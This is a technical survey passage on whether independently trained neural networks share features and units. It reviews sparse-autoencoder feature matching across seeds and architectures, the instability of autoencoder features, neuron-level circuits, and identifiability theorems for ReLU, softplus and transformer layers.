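Suppose two networks each represent three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃. Each feature is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, and no two are positive on the same input. Network A has the units a₁ = f₁ − f₂ and a₂ = f₃. Network B has the units b₁ = f₁ − f₃ and b₂ = f₂.

Neither network loses any information. When a₁ is positive, f₁ is active, and when a₁ is negative, f₂ is active. So ReLU(a₁) equals f₁ and ReLU(−a₁) equals f₂, and the same trick recovers f₁ and f₃ from b₁. If the features vary equally and are rare enough to be almost uncorrelated, the units have these correlations:

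| | b₁ = f₁ − f₃ | b₂ = f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = f₁ − f₂ | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| a₂ = f₃ | −0.71 | 0 |

The best one-to-one matching averages 0.25. A linear map doesn't solve the problem either, unlike in the earlier example of two networks with rotated axes. The best linear map from A explains 75% of the variance of b₁ and 50% of the variance of b₂. But if we first recover the features from each network, all three features match perfectly.

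### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers try to learn them with a sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations h on one input and computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The code z has many more entries than h. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some designs encourage this sparsity with an L1 penalty, and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. For network A above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

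Features, like units, come in an arbitrary order, so any comparison starts with finding which ones match. If two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare the features' directions, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Directions from different networks lie in different spaces, so researchers instead correlate the features' activations on the same inputs, as Li and colleagues did with units in 2015.

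### Matching features instead of units

Longon, Klindt and Khosla work out in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* when superposition lowers match scores. When two networks encode the same uncorrelated features, one-to-one matching gives a perfect score only if both mix the features into their units in the same way, apart from order and sign. They also prove that a method that recovers the features exactly would restore a perfect score, provided that each input activates few features and the mixing roughly preserves distances between such inputs.

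One experiment tested whether training produces different mixtures by training small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units, with two seeds for each size. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs. The weights show directly which features each unit encodes. The two networks of each size arranged the features they both represented so differently that almost no unit had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

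Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network separately and applied soft matching to the features. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, and came close to 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. It fell with 8 units, possibly because the two networks had kept few of the same features.

The results for full-sized networks were less uniform. In two vision transformers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, features matched better than units at both layers tested, and the difference was larger at the deeper layer. In two ResNet50s, features matched better than units at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one. The intermediate layer may have so little superposition that the autoencoders' errors worsen the match more than separating the features improves it.

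In linear regression, one network's features generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. Replacing units with features also improved predictions of responses in human visual cortex, by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. But one network's features predicted the other's features worse than units predicted units, except in the largest toy networks. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, reordering one set would have predicted the other without error. At least one autoencoder in each pair must therefore have missed or distorted many of the features.

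### Scores that ignore axes are misled too

CKA and linear regression ignore a layer's axes, so they might seem safe from this problem. In the small example, though, CKA is only 0.6 for two networks with identical features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, explain why. Let M be the table of weights that mixes n features into m units, and let G = MᵀM, whose entries are the dot products between the features' directions. For uncorrelated features of equal variance,

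CKA ≈ ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ / (‖G_A‖ ‖G_B‖)

where ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA therefore compares how the features are arranged relative to one another. In the example, f₁ and f₂ point in opposite directions in A but are perpendicular in B. The same formula holds for representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that correlates two networks' tables of similarities between inputs.

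If both networks mix the features at random and independently, the formula gives about m/(m + n). Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would have a CKA of only 0.09. Two networks of 400 units that encode 1,000 features each but share only half of them would have a higher CKA, about 0.14, despite having less in common. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. However, networks trained by the same recipe may arrange their features in related ways, which would make the distortion smaller.

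The features may still be recoverable when this score is low. If k of n features are active at a time, roughly k·ln(n/k) units are enough to recover them, or about 46 units when ten of 1,000 features are active. In simulations with more units than this, autoencoders trained on the true features brought the regression score back to nearly 1. Autoencoders trained only on the units' activity achieved most of this improvement. Liu and colleagues gave these autoencoders exactly as many entries as there were true features, a number nobody knows for a real network.

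They also tested pairs of pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, and found that one model's sparse features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of shared features, because they trained the two autoencoders jointly. Each code had to reconstruct both models' activations, so the training rewarded prediction across models.

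### Features across language models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each block. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature, from any layer, that correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. Two further comparisons show how much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders rather than the models.

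| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The seed of the Pythia model | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

The average agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same model is 0.19 short of perfect. Using models trained from different seeds lowers the average by another 0.05, and using different architectures lowers it by 0.02 more. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba could therefore come from the autoencoders. The same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity between the two models.

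More than 30% of the Pythia features correlated above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba. But the closest matches were mostly between features that respond to a single token, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Any model has to represent the current token, so we learn little from these matches about how the models process that information afterward. Features with more complex meanings typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In some of these pairs, both features responded to the same theme, but different examples activated them most strongly.

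Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features matched across models also have similar geometric relations within each model. They paired features by activation correlation and dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required the two features to share a keyword among their top tokens, and usually dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 10–30% of pairs remained. They then used SVCCA to test whether a linear map could align the directions of the paired features.

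| Comparison | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, emotion features only | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, calendar features only | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The low scores for random pairs show that the similarity depends on matching the right features. But the scores describe only the features that passed the filters, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the models share 70% of their features. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between features, gave a much lower score of 0.195 for the Gemma pair, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. So the two arrangements have related directions but quite different distances.

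As a further control, Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the real Pythia-70M with autoencoders trained on a version with random weights. They found little similarity, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because these autoencoders had relatively little training data. With the same amount of data, only 2–4% of pairs survived even when both models were real.

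### Different features from the same network

The most serious objection to matching features is that the features depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

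Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and only 30% did for autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

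By this test, a network would share only 42% of its features with an exact copy of itself. A low matching rate between two networks is therefore uninformative unless researchers also report the rate for two autoencoders trained on the same network.

The features without partners were harder to interpret on average than shared ones, but many had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in the titles of court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses many features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

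The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which may have helped them reach 0.81.

### Which features return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other autoencoders contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions and allows several features to match the same direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with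 Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a lenient and a strict count. Reporting both would make results easier to compare across studies.

The 75% is an average over two different groups of features. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. These proportions depend on the type of autoencoder.

| Type (average active features) | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of runs | Features in at least 95% of runs |
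|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (62) | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (64) | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK (64) | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the more reproducible types reconstruct the activations less accurately. Reproducible directions also don't necessarily represent single features. A layer's principal directions come out the same every time, yet nobody expects each of them to represent one.

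Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and their automatically generated explanations more often described fragments of words. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

In a control experiment, an untrained GPT-2 had far fewer stable features, which supports using stability as a test. Automatic methods could still produce plausible explanations for many of its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a related finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random features did as well as trained ones on several common tests. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore have little to do with what the network learned.

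The directions of the unstable features lie mostly in a smaller subspace than those of the stable features, and the main directions of that subspace in one run describe the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different directions within the same subspace. Li and colleagues proposed much the same for units in 2015.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how this can happen. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well.

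In GPT-2, however, the unstable features fill about 60% of the full space by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of dimension. Even two random subspaces of that size would capture about 60% of each other, so the evidence for a common subspace is strongest for its leading directions. The researchers also caution that some unstable features may have other causes.

They also built new autoencoders by pooling the features that recurred most often across runs and briefly training the result. These explained nearly as much variance as ordinary autoencoders. Comparing networks with such pooled features could reduce the effect of the autoencoder's seed.

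A close match in direction may not be enough, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Removing them would then have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

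### Separate functions in shared units

Units can mix whole tasks as well as features. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each pair of tasks, they searched for two parts of the network, one for each task, such that removing either part harmed only its own task.

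They ran the search three times, building the parts from whole units, from axes after a rotation, and from axes after a more general linear map. A score of 0 means they found no such separation for these two tasks.

| Activation function | Whole units | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks depend on separate subspaces, though not on separate groups of units. Tanh gives the network a privileged basis, but that doesn't guarantee that the network's functions line up with its units.

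Saha and colleagues distinguish these subspaces from the features that sparse autoencoders are designed to find, since a subspace can serve one task without containing any single interpretable direction. The experiment examines how each network is organized rather than how networks match, but it suggests another way to compare them. One could find the subspace that serves a given task in each network and test how similar the two subspaces are. Two tanh networks could have very similar subspaces and still have few matching units.

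### Circuits made of neurons

Some recent evidence favors going back to individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behavior. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They kept a chosen set of components active, fixed all the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They also removed the chosen set to check that the preference disappeared.

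Earlier comparisons had found that circuits needed far more neurons than autoencoder features. Those comparisons measured an MLP's output, after its final weight matrix had mixed the hidden units together, and Arora and colleagues trace much of the gap to that choice. Measuring the hidden units themselves, where the activation function acts, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence as well, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits as small as those built from autoencoder features.

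This result doesn't show that each neuron encodes only one feature. De Varda and colleagues, who cite it as part of a return to native units, point out that an axis can be special without having a single meaning. A neuron that mixes several features could also recur in another network if both networks arranged their features the same way.

Researchers can compare neurons between networks without first training autoencoders, whose random seeds could create mismatches. But a small circuit of neurons in one model may have no counterpart in another. Only a few percent of neurons are universal in the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, and Arora and colleagues did not test whether the neurons in their circuits recur across seeds. Tracing the same behavior in several models trained from different seeds would show whether the neurons that matter most for it are also the most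 likely to have matches in the other models.

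## Theorems on when networks must share their axes

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which any two networks must match, whereas experiments show only how well particular pairs match. These theorems get their name because they establish how much of a network's internals its behavior determines. The weakest theorems guarantee only that we could work out one network's internal state from the other's. The strongest ones guarantee that single units match, but they need much stronger assumptions.

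### Agreement up to an invertible map

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers systems that perform almost as well as possible on the same tasks. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary, if two such systems are both minimal (roughly, neither has more internal state than it needs), there must be an invertible map between their internal states.

An invertible map can be complicated. For example, one system might store the numbers (x₁, x₂) and another (x₁³, x₂ + x₁²). Each pair determines the other, but no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives either of the second system's numbers. A guarantee that an invertible map exists therefore doesn't imply that a linear map would fit well, let alone that any unit has a counterpart.

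*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a similar guarantee of agreement for the variables that different agents use to explain the same observations. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that explains observed ones, as the temperature of a room explains the readings of several thermometers. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common. If two variables both meet this description, each determines the other, so agents that use natural latents can in principle translate between their concepts. The paper gives intuitive reasons to expect systems with limited capacity to represent such variables, but its guarantee doesn't cover how a network would encode them in its units.

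### Agreement up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved a stronger result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers networks that choose among labels by taking dot products, as most classifiers and language models do. The probability of label y on input x is proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's output and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability on every input. Comparing each label with a reference label y₀ then gives

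f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

Each label gives one linear equation. If the layer has n units and n of the label differences are linearly independent in both networks, we can solve these equations to write f as an invertible linear map of f′.

The result requires at least n + 1 labels for a layer of n units. A language model with 768 units in its last layer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens meets this requirement. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 units has only ten labels, so the equations determine at most nine directions and leave the rest of the layer undetermined. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared high-variance directions in such a layer.

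These assumptions can't determine the axes, because applying the same rotation to f and g leaves every dot product unchanged. A theorem about units has to use the activation function.

### The changes a ReLU layer permits

Let z hold a layer's values just before the ReLU, and suppose another version of the layer has the values Az instead, for some invertible matrix A. The next layer can compensate on every input only if some matrix C satisfies

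ReLU(Az) = C · ReLU(z) for every z

Few matrices A allow this. If an input sets one unit to −1 and the others to 0, the right side is zero, so no entry of Az can be positive and no entry in that unit's column of A can be negative. If the input sets the unit to +1 instead, that column of A must equal the same column of C. This holds for every unit, so A and C are the same matrix, with no negative entries.

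Now suppose one row of A had two positive entries, p and q. If an input sets the unit corresponding to p to 1 and the unit corresponding to q to −1, the right side is p and the left side is ReLU(p − q), which is smaller than p. The two sides must be equal, so each row can have only one positive entry. An invertible matrix of this kind can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

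This argument derives the ReLU case from Godfrey and colleagues' list of permitted changes. It also explains why Brown and colleagues' later layers could not undo a random rotation even after retraining. But it only covers ways to rewrite one network without changing what it computes. Two networks trained from different seeds need not be rewritten versions of each other, as we saw with the earlier pair that had four ReLUs each.

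### Weak and strong alignment

Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, independently trained networks must be related in this way. They build on the contravariance principle, an informal idea from Cao and Yamins (2024) that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar.

They call networks A and B weakly aligned at a layer if

z^B = T·z^A + a

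on all the task's inputs, where z^A and z^B are the values before the activation function, a is a constant vector, and the matrix T never maps two different vectors to the same one. The networks are strongly aligned if every unit in A has its own partner in B whose value is the same apart from a constant factor. With a ReLU the factor can be any number except zero. With a softplus it must be 1. AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units that have an exact partner of this kind.

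A ReLU unit has a crease wherever its value before the ReLU is zero, because the slope of its output changes there. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the crease and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. The used units must also have separate creases, since units that share a crease can cancel each other's effect.

To measure how hard a task is for a layer, they define m(ε) as the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same overall design can reach a loss of at most ε. If A reaches that loss, the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and their axes meet the conditions above, then

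AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. If a layer has 512 units and the task requires 384 used axes, at least 75% of the units must have exact partners. If the task requires only 40, the bound guarantees partners for just 8%.

The ratio m/d is a minimum. The theorem matches every used axis in A, including any that the task could do without.

### Why a crease fixes an axis

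Suppose the next layer must compute

f(z₁, z₂) = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

for all values of z₁ and z₂. The slope of f changes along two lines, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and nowhere else. A network with two hidden units can reproduce these changes only if one unit has its crease on each line. The solution is unique apart from the order of the units and positive rescaling.

No output weights let the rotated ReLU layer in the earlier example reproduce the target. Its two units apply ReLU to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and both return 0 on the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), while the target is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. The hidden values before the ReLU are an exact linear function of z₁ and z₂, but the layer's creases lie along the diagonals, where the target has none.

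An easier target leaves the axes free, as in the earlier pair of networks with four ReLUs each. The linear function 3z₁ + z₂, for instance, equals

3[ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(−z₁)] + [ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(−z₂)]

and, with u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂, it also equals

2[ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)] + [ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v)]

Both versions are exact. Within each pair, the two units have the same crease and their changes of slope cancel, so the creases can lie in any two independent directions. The task doesn't require any used axes. If the inputs stay between −10 and 10, the network can compute 3·ReLU(z₁ + 10) + ReLU(z₂ + 10) − 40 without either ReLU switching off, so m is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

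The general proof follows the same reasoning. Weak alignment at both layers gives us two routes from A's values at the first layer to B's values at the second. We can apply A's ReLU layer and then a linear map, or a linear map and then B's ReLU layer. (Both maps may also add a constant.) The routes give the same result, so they have the same creases. The linear maps add no creases. They also remove none, because they keep different vectors different, so a nonzero change of slope stays nonzero. Every used crease in A must therefore coincide with a crease in B.

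The crease of a unit in A is where z_j = 0, and the crease of its match in B is where some weighted sum of A's values, plus a constant, equals zero. If two such functions are zero in the same places, they must be proportional, so B's unit is a rescaled copy of A's. The scaling factor can be negative because a unit's crease is in the same place whichever side the unit is active on.

A softplus curves everywhere instead of having a crease. Along a straight line through the layer's space, each unit adds a bump of curvature whose width and position depend on its weights. Yamins and Nayebi use Fourier analysis to separate the bumps and match them between the networks.

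### When the linear fit is imperfect

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the linear fits at the two layers, and let AxisAlign^θ be the fraction of A's used units with a partner that scores at least θ. Then

AxisAlign^θ ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

where ‖W‖ measures how much B's next layer can magnify a difference and κ is a positive constant that depends on θ. As the two errors shrink to zero, every axis that the task requires must eventually find a partner.

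The matching score is stricter than it may look. For two units with mean zero and correlation r, it equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2), so a score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4 between matched units, which gives a score of only 0.45.

The proof shows that κ is greater than zero but doesn't give its value. If κ is small, even a good linear fit leaves the right side of the inequality negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not estimated κ for any real architecture, so we can't yet say how good a fit has to be.

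### Working backward from the last layer

The results so far assume that neighboring layers already agree up to a linear map. In their zippering theorem, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if networks agree at one late layer, they also agree at the layers before it. They named the theorem after the measured pattern in which networks agree before each activation function and diverge after it.

The proof writes the late layer's values in two ways, once using each network's previous layer:

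b + Σ v_j φ(g_j(x)) = b′ + Σ v′_i φ(g′_i(x))

Here φ is the activation function, v_j holds the outgoing weights of unit j, and g_j(x) is the unit's input to φ. If this equation forces the units to match, the previous layer is strongly aligned. Strong alignment is also a linear relation, so we can repeat the argument one layer earlier, and so on toward the input.

The matching is harder here because g_j is a function of the network's original input, with bends from all the layers below. A single crease may not be enough to identify it. Suppose one unit's value before the ReLU is x and another's is x − ReLU(−x − 1). These values differ only when x is below −1, where both are negative and the ReLU turns them into 0. At x = −3, for example, they are −3 and −5. The two units therefore have the same output on every input.

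The theorem therefore requires each layer to be minimal, meaning that every unit affects the next layer and has a crease, or a softplus equivalent, that no other unit in the layer shares. This excludes duplicates and opposite pairs. For ReLU networks, all the creases of one unit must also match creases of a single unit in the other network, and together those creases must identify the whole function g_j. Yamins and Nayebi describe this last requirement as blunt and think there may be a better way to handle ReLUs.

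The parameters must also be generic, which excludes rare coincidences that occur only at exact weight values. One such coincidence is the identity

σ(η − σ(t)) + σ(η − σ(κ − t)) = κ

where σ is the softplus and κ now stands for σ(η). It lets two networks produce the same output from different hidden units. With η = 0 and t = 0, for example, the two terms are about 0.41 and 0.29, and one network can use the first while the other uses the second. Yamins and Nayebi report that ChatGPT-5.5-Pro took several hours to find this example. It requires some weights to equal exactly −1 or 0. The networks they build from it have 12 free parameters, and a general network of that size has 15, so weights drawn at random would almost never produce it.

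But training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favor the exceptional settings, for example by pushing weights toward zero. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this but leave the question open.

### How errors grow on the way back

The approximate zippering theorem allows a small error e at the late layer. For a layer r with d units, it gives

AxisAlign^θ ≥ 1 − e²·L² / ((1 − θ)²c²d)

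where L is the product of one constant for each layer between r and the late layer. Each constant limits how much an error can grow in one step back. For ReLU networks, with units scaled to a standard size, c is 1. The error must also be small enough at every step for the matching argument to apply.

Suppose each layer has 512 units, each step multiplies the error by up to 3, and we want at least half of the units to have partners with a correlation of 0.98. One layer back, the bound requires e to be at most 0.53, and five layers back, at most 0.0066. The factor of 3 is made up because Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real networks.

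The constants are likely to be large in networks with redundant units. Each is inversely proportional to the smallest effect that a small change in a layer's parameters can have on its output. If two units are near-duplicates, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the output, so the constant is very large. The guarantee can then be too weak to be useful even when the layer satisfies the condition.

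### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks, and even between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. This may not apply to modern networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data and so may not learn minimal solutions.

They reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, d, not with the total number of parameters. A network can have many equivalent weight settings and still use most of the units in each layer. They also note that larger language models keep improving when data and computing power grow with them, which suggests that the models use the extra capacity. They guess that m/d is often moderate or high, and propose estimating it by narrowing a layer and retraining, or by removing units until performance drops.

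The small number of matches is hard to reconcile with a high ratio unless some other condition fails. Only about one in twelve conv4 units in the 2015 networks had a recognizable partner, and only a few percent of MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia are universal. If most units were required and the linear fits were close enough for the theorem to apply, most units should have had near-perfect partners.

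Searching the wrong layer can explain only some of the missing matches. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of their theorem for networks of different depths, in which the matches for one layer's units may be spread over several nearby layers. Li and colleagues compared only corresponding layers, so they could have missed such matches. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer and still found few matches.

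Alternatively, m may be small. If GPT-2 small works almost normally without its non-universal neurons, as Nandan and colleagues' doubtful result suggests, the theorem would guarantee partners for only about 5% of its MLP neurons.

The most doubtful assumption may be that two networks trained on the same task compute nearly the same function. The exact theorems require them to agree throughout a continuous region of inputs, because a crease can't be located from a finite set of points. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can classify some images differently and assign different confidence to many others. Training fits both networks to the same examples but leaves their outputs on other inputs partly undetermined. The resulting differences add to the error at the last layer, which the backward steps can then multiply.

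Existing experiments test only indirectly whether harder tasks produce more shared axes. Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds but their weights more different. That supports the general principle, but networks can have similar dynamics without having matching units. In Kapoor and colleagues' ResNet-18s, units matched slightly less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, an easier task with a tenth as many categories. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because m depends on both the task and the loss a network reaches, and the losses on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. A better test would vary the difficulty of one task while keeping the architecture fixed, and count the units with close matches.

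Yamins and Nayebi also suggest that researchers stop looking for the right similarity measure, since a good linear fit and matching axes are equivalent when the theorem applies. They make an exception for CKA and representational similarity analysis, which duplicate units can distort. If one network has two uncorrelated units of equal variance and another has nine copies of the first and one of the second, the linear fit is perfect but the CKA is 0.78. However, Nelson and colleagues' fits showed that the choice between linear maps and permutations still matters for trained networks.

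### What must match in a transformer

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi prove different guarantees for different components.

| Component | What must match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Every used unit, up to order and scale | Units that the task doesn't use |
| Attention heads | Every used head's attention pattern and output | The query, key and value coordinates inside the head |
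| Residual stream | The space, up to a linear map | The axes |

A block first adds the output of its attention heads to the residual stream and then adds the output of its MLP. The proof works backward through these steps, starting from a linear relation between the two models' residual streams at the end of a block. It matches the hidden units of the MLPs and subtracts their contributions, which leaves a linear relation between the residual streams just before the MLPs. It then matches and subtracts the attention heads in the same way, which leaves a linear relation at the start of the block.

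For attention, the theorem requires that each used head do something no other head in its model does, and that a single head in the other model reproduce all of it. The theorem does not apply if several heads in one model together do what a single head does in the other.

Layer normalization complicates the subtraction because it removes any constant added equally to every coordinate, so (5, 3) and (3, 1) give the same output. Yamins and Nayebi use this to construct two models that produce the same output from residual streams that no linear map relates. They show that such cases require special parameter values, unless the architecture forces the cancellation.

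The theorem does not fix the residual stream's axes, because one can change them and adjust the surrounding matrices without affecting what the model computes. If the change is a random invertible matrix, no new coordinate will match an original one. The proof assumes an idealized design that permits every such change. Real normalization layers rule out many of these changes, though Elhage and colleagues rotated a whole model with little loss after a small edit to its normalization.

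Yamins and Nayebi use this result to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no common axes in vision transformers, and they suggest looking inside the MLPs and attention heads instead. Universal MLP neurons are scarce in language models, which is less encouraging. This scarcity doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers the activation functions ReLU and softplus, and GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU. Yamins and Nayebi expect the result for neighboring layers to carry over to GELU but say that extending zippering would need new mathematics.

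The residual stream's axes are not entirely arbitrary in practice. de Varda and colleagues found that the average match between language models fell only slightly when they randomly rotated one model. The theorem allows this, because it shows only that a model's function doesn't determine the axes, and training could still favor some of them. If this small preference for certain axes doesn't come from the function, it probably comes from the Adam optimizer or the normalization layers.

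The theory predicts a much larger drop inside the MLPs, at least where most hidden units are used. Researchers could check this by applying the rotation test to both the residual stream and the MLP units of the same pairs of models.
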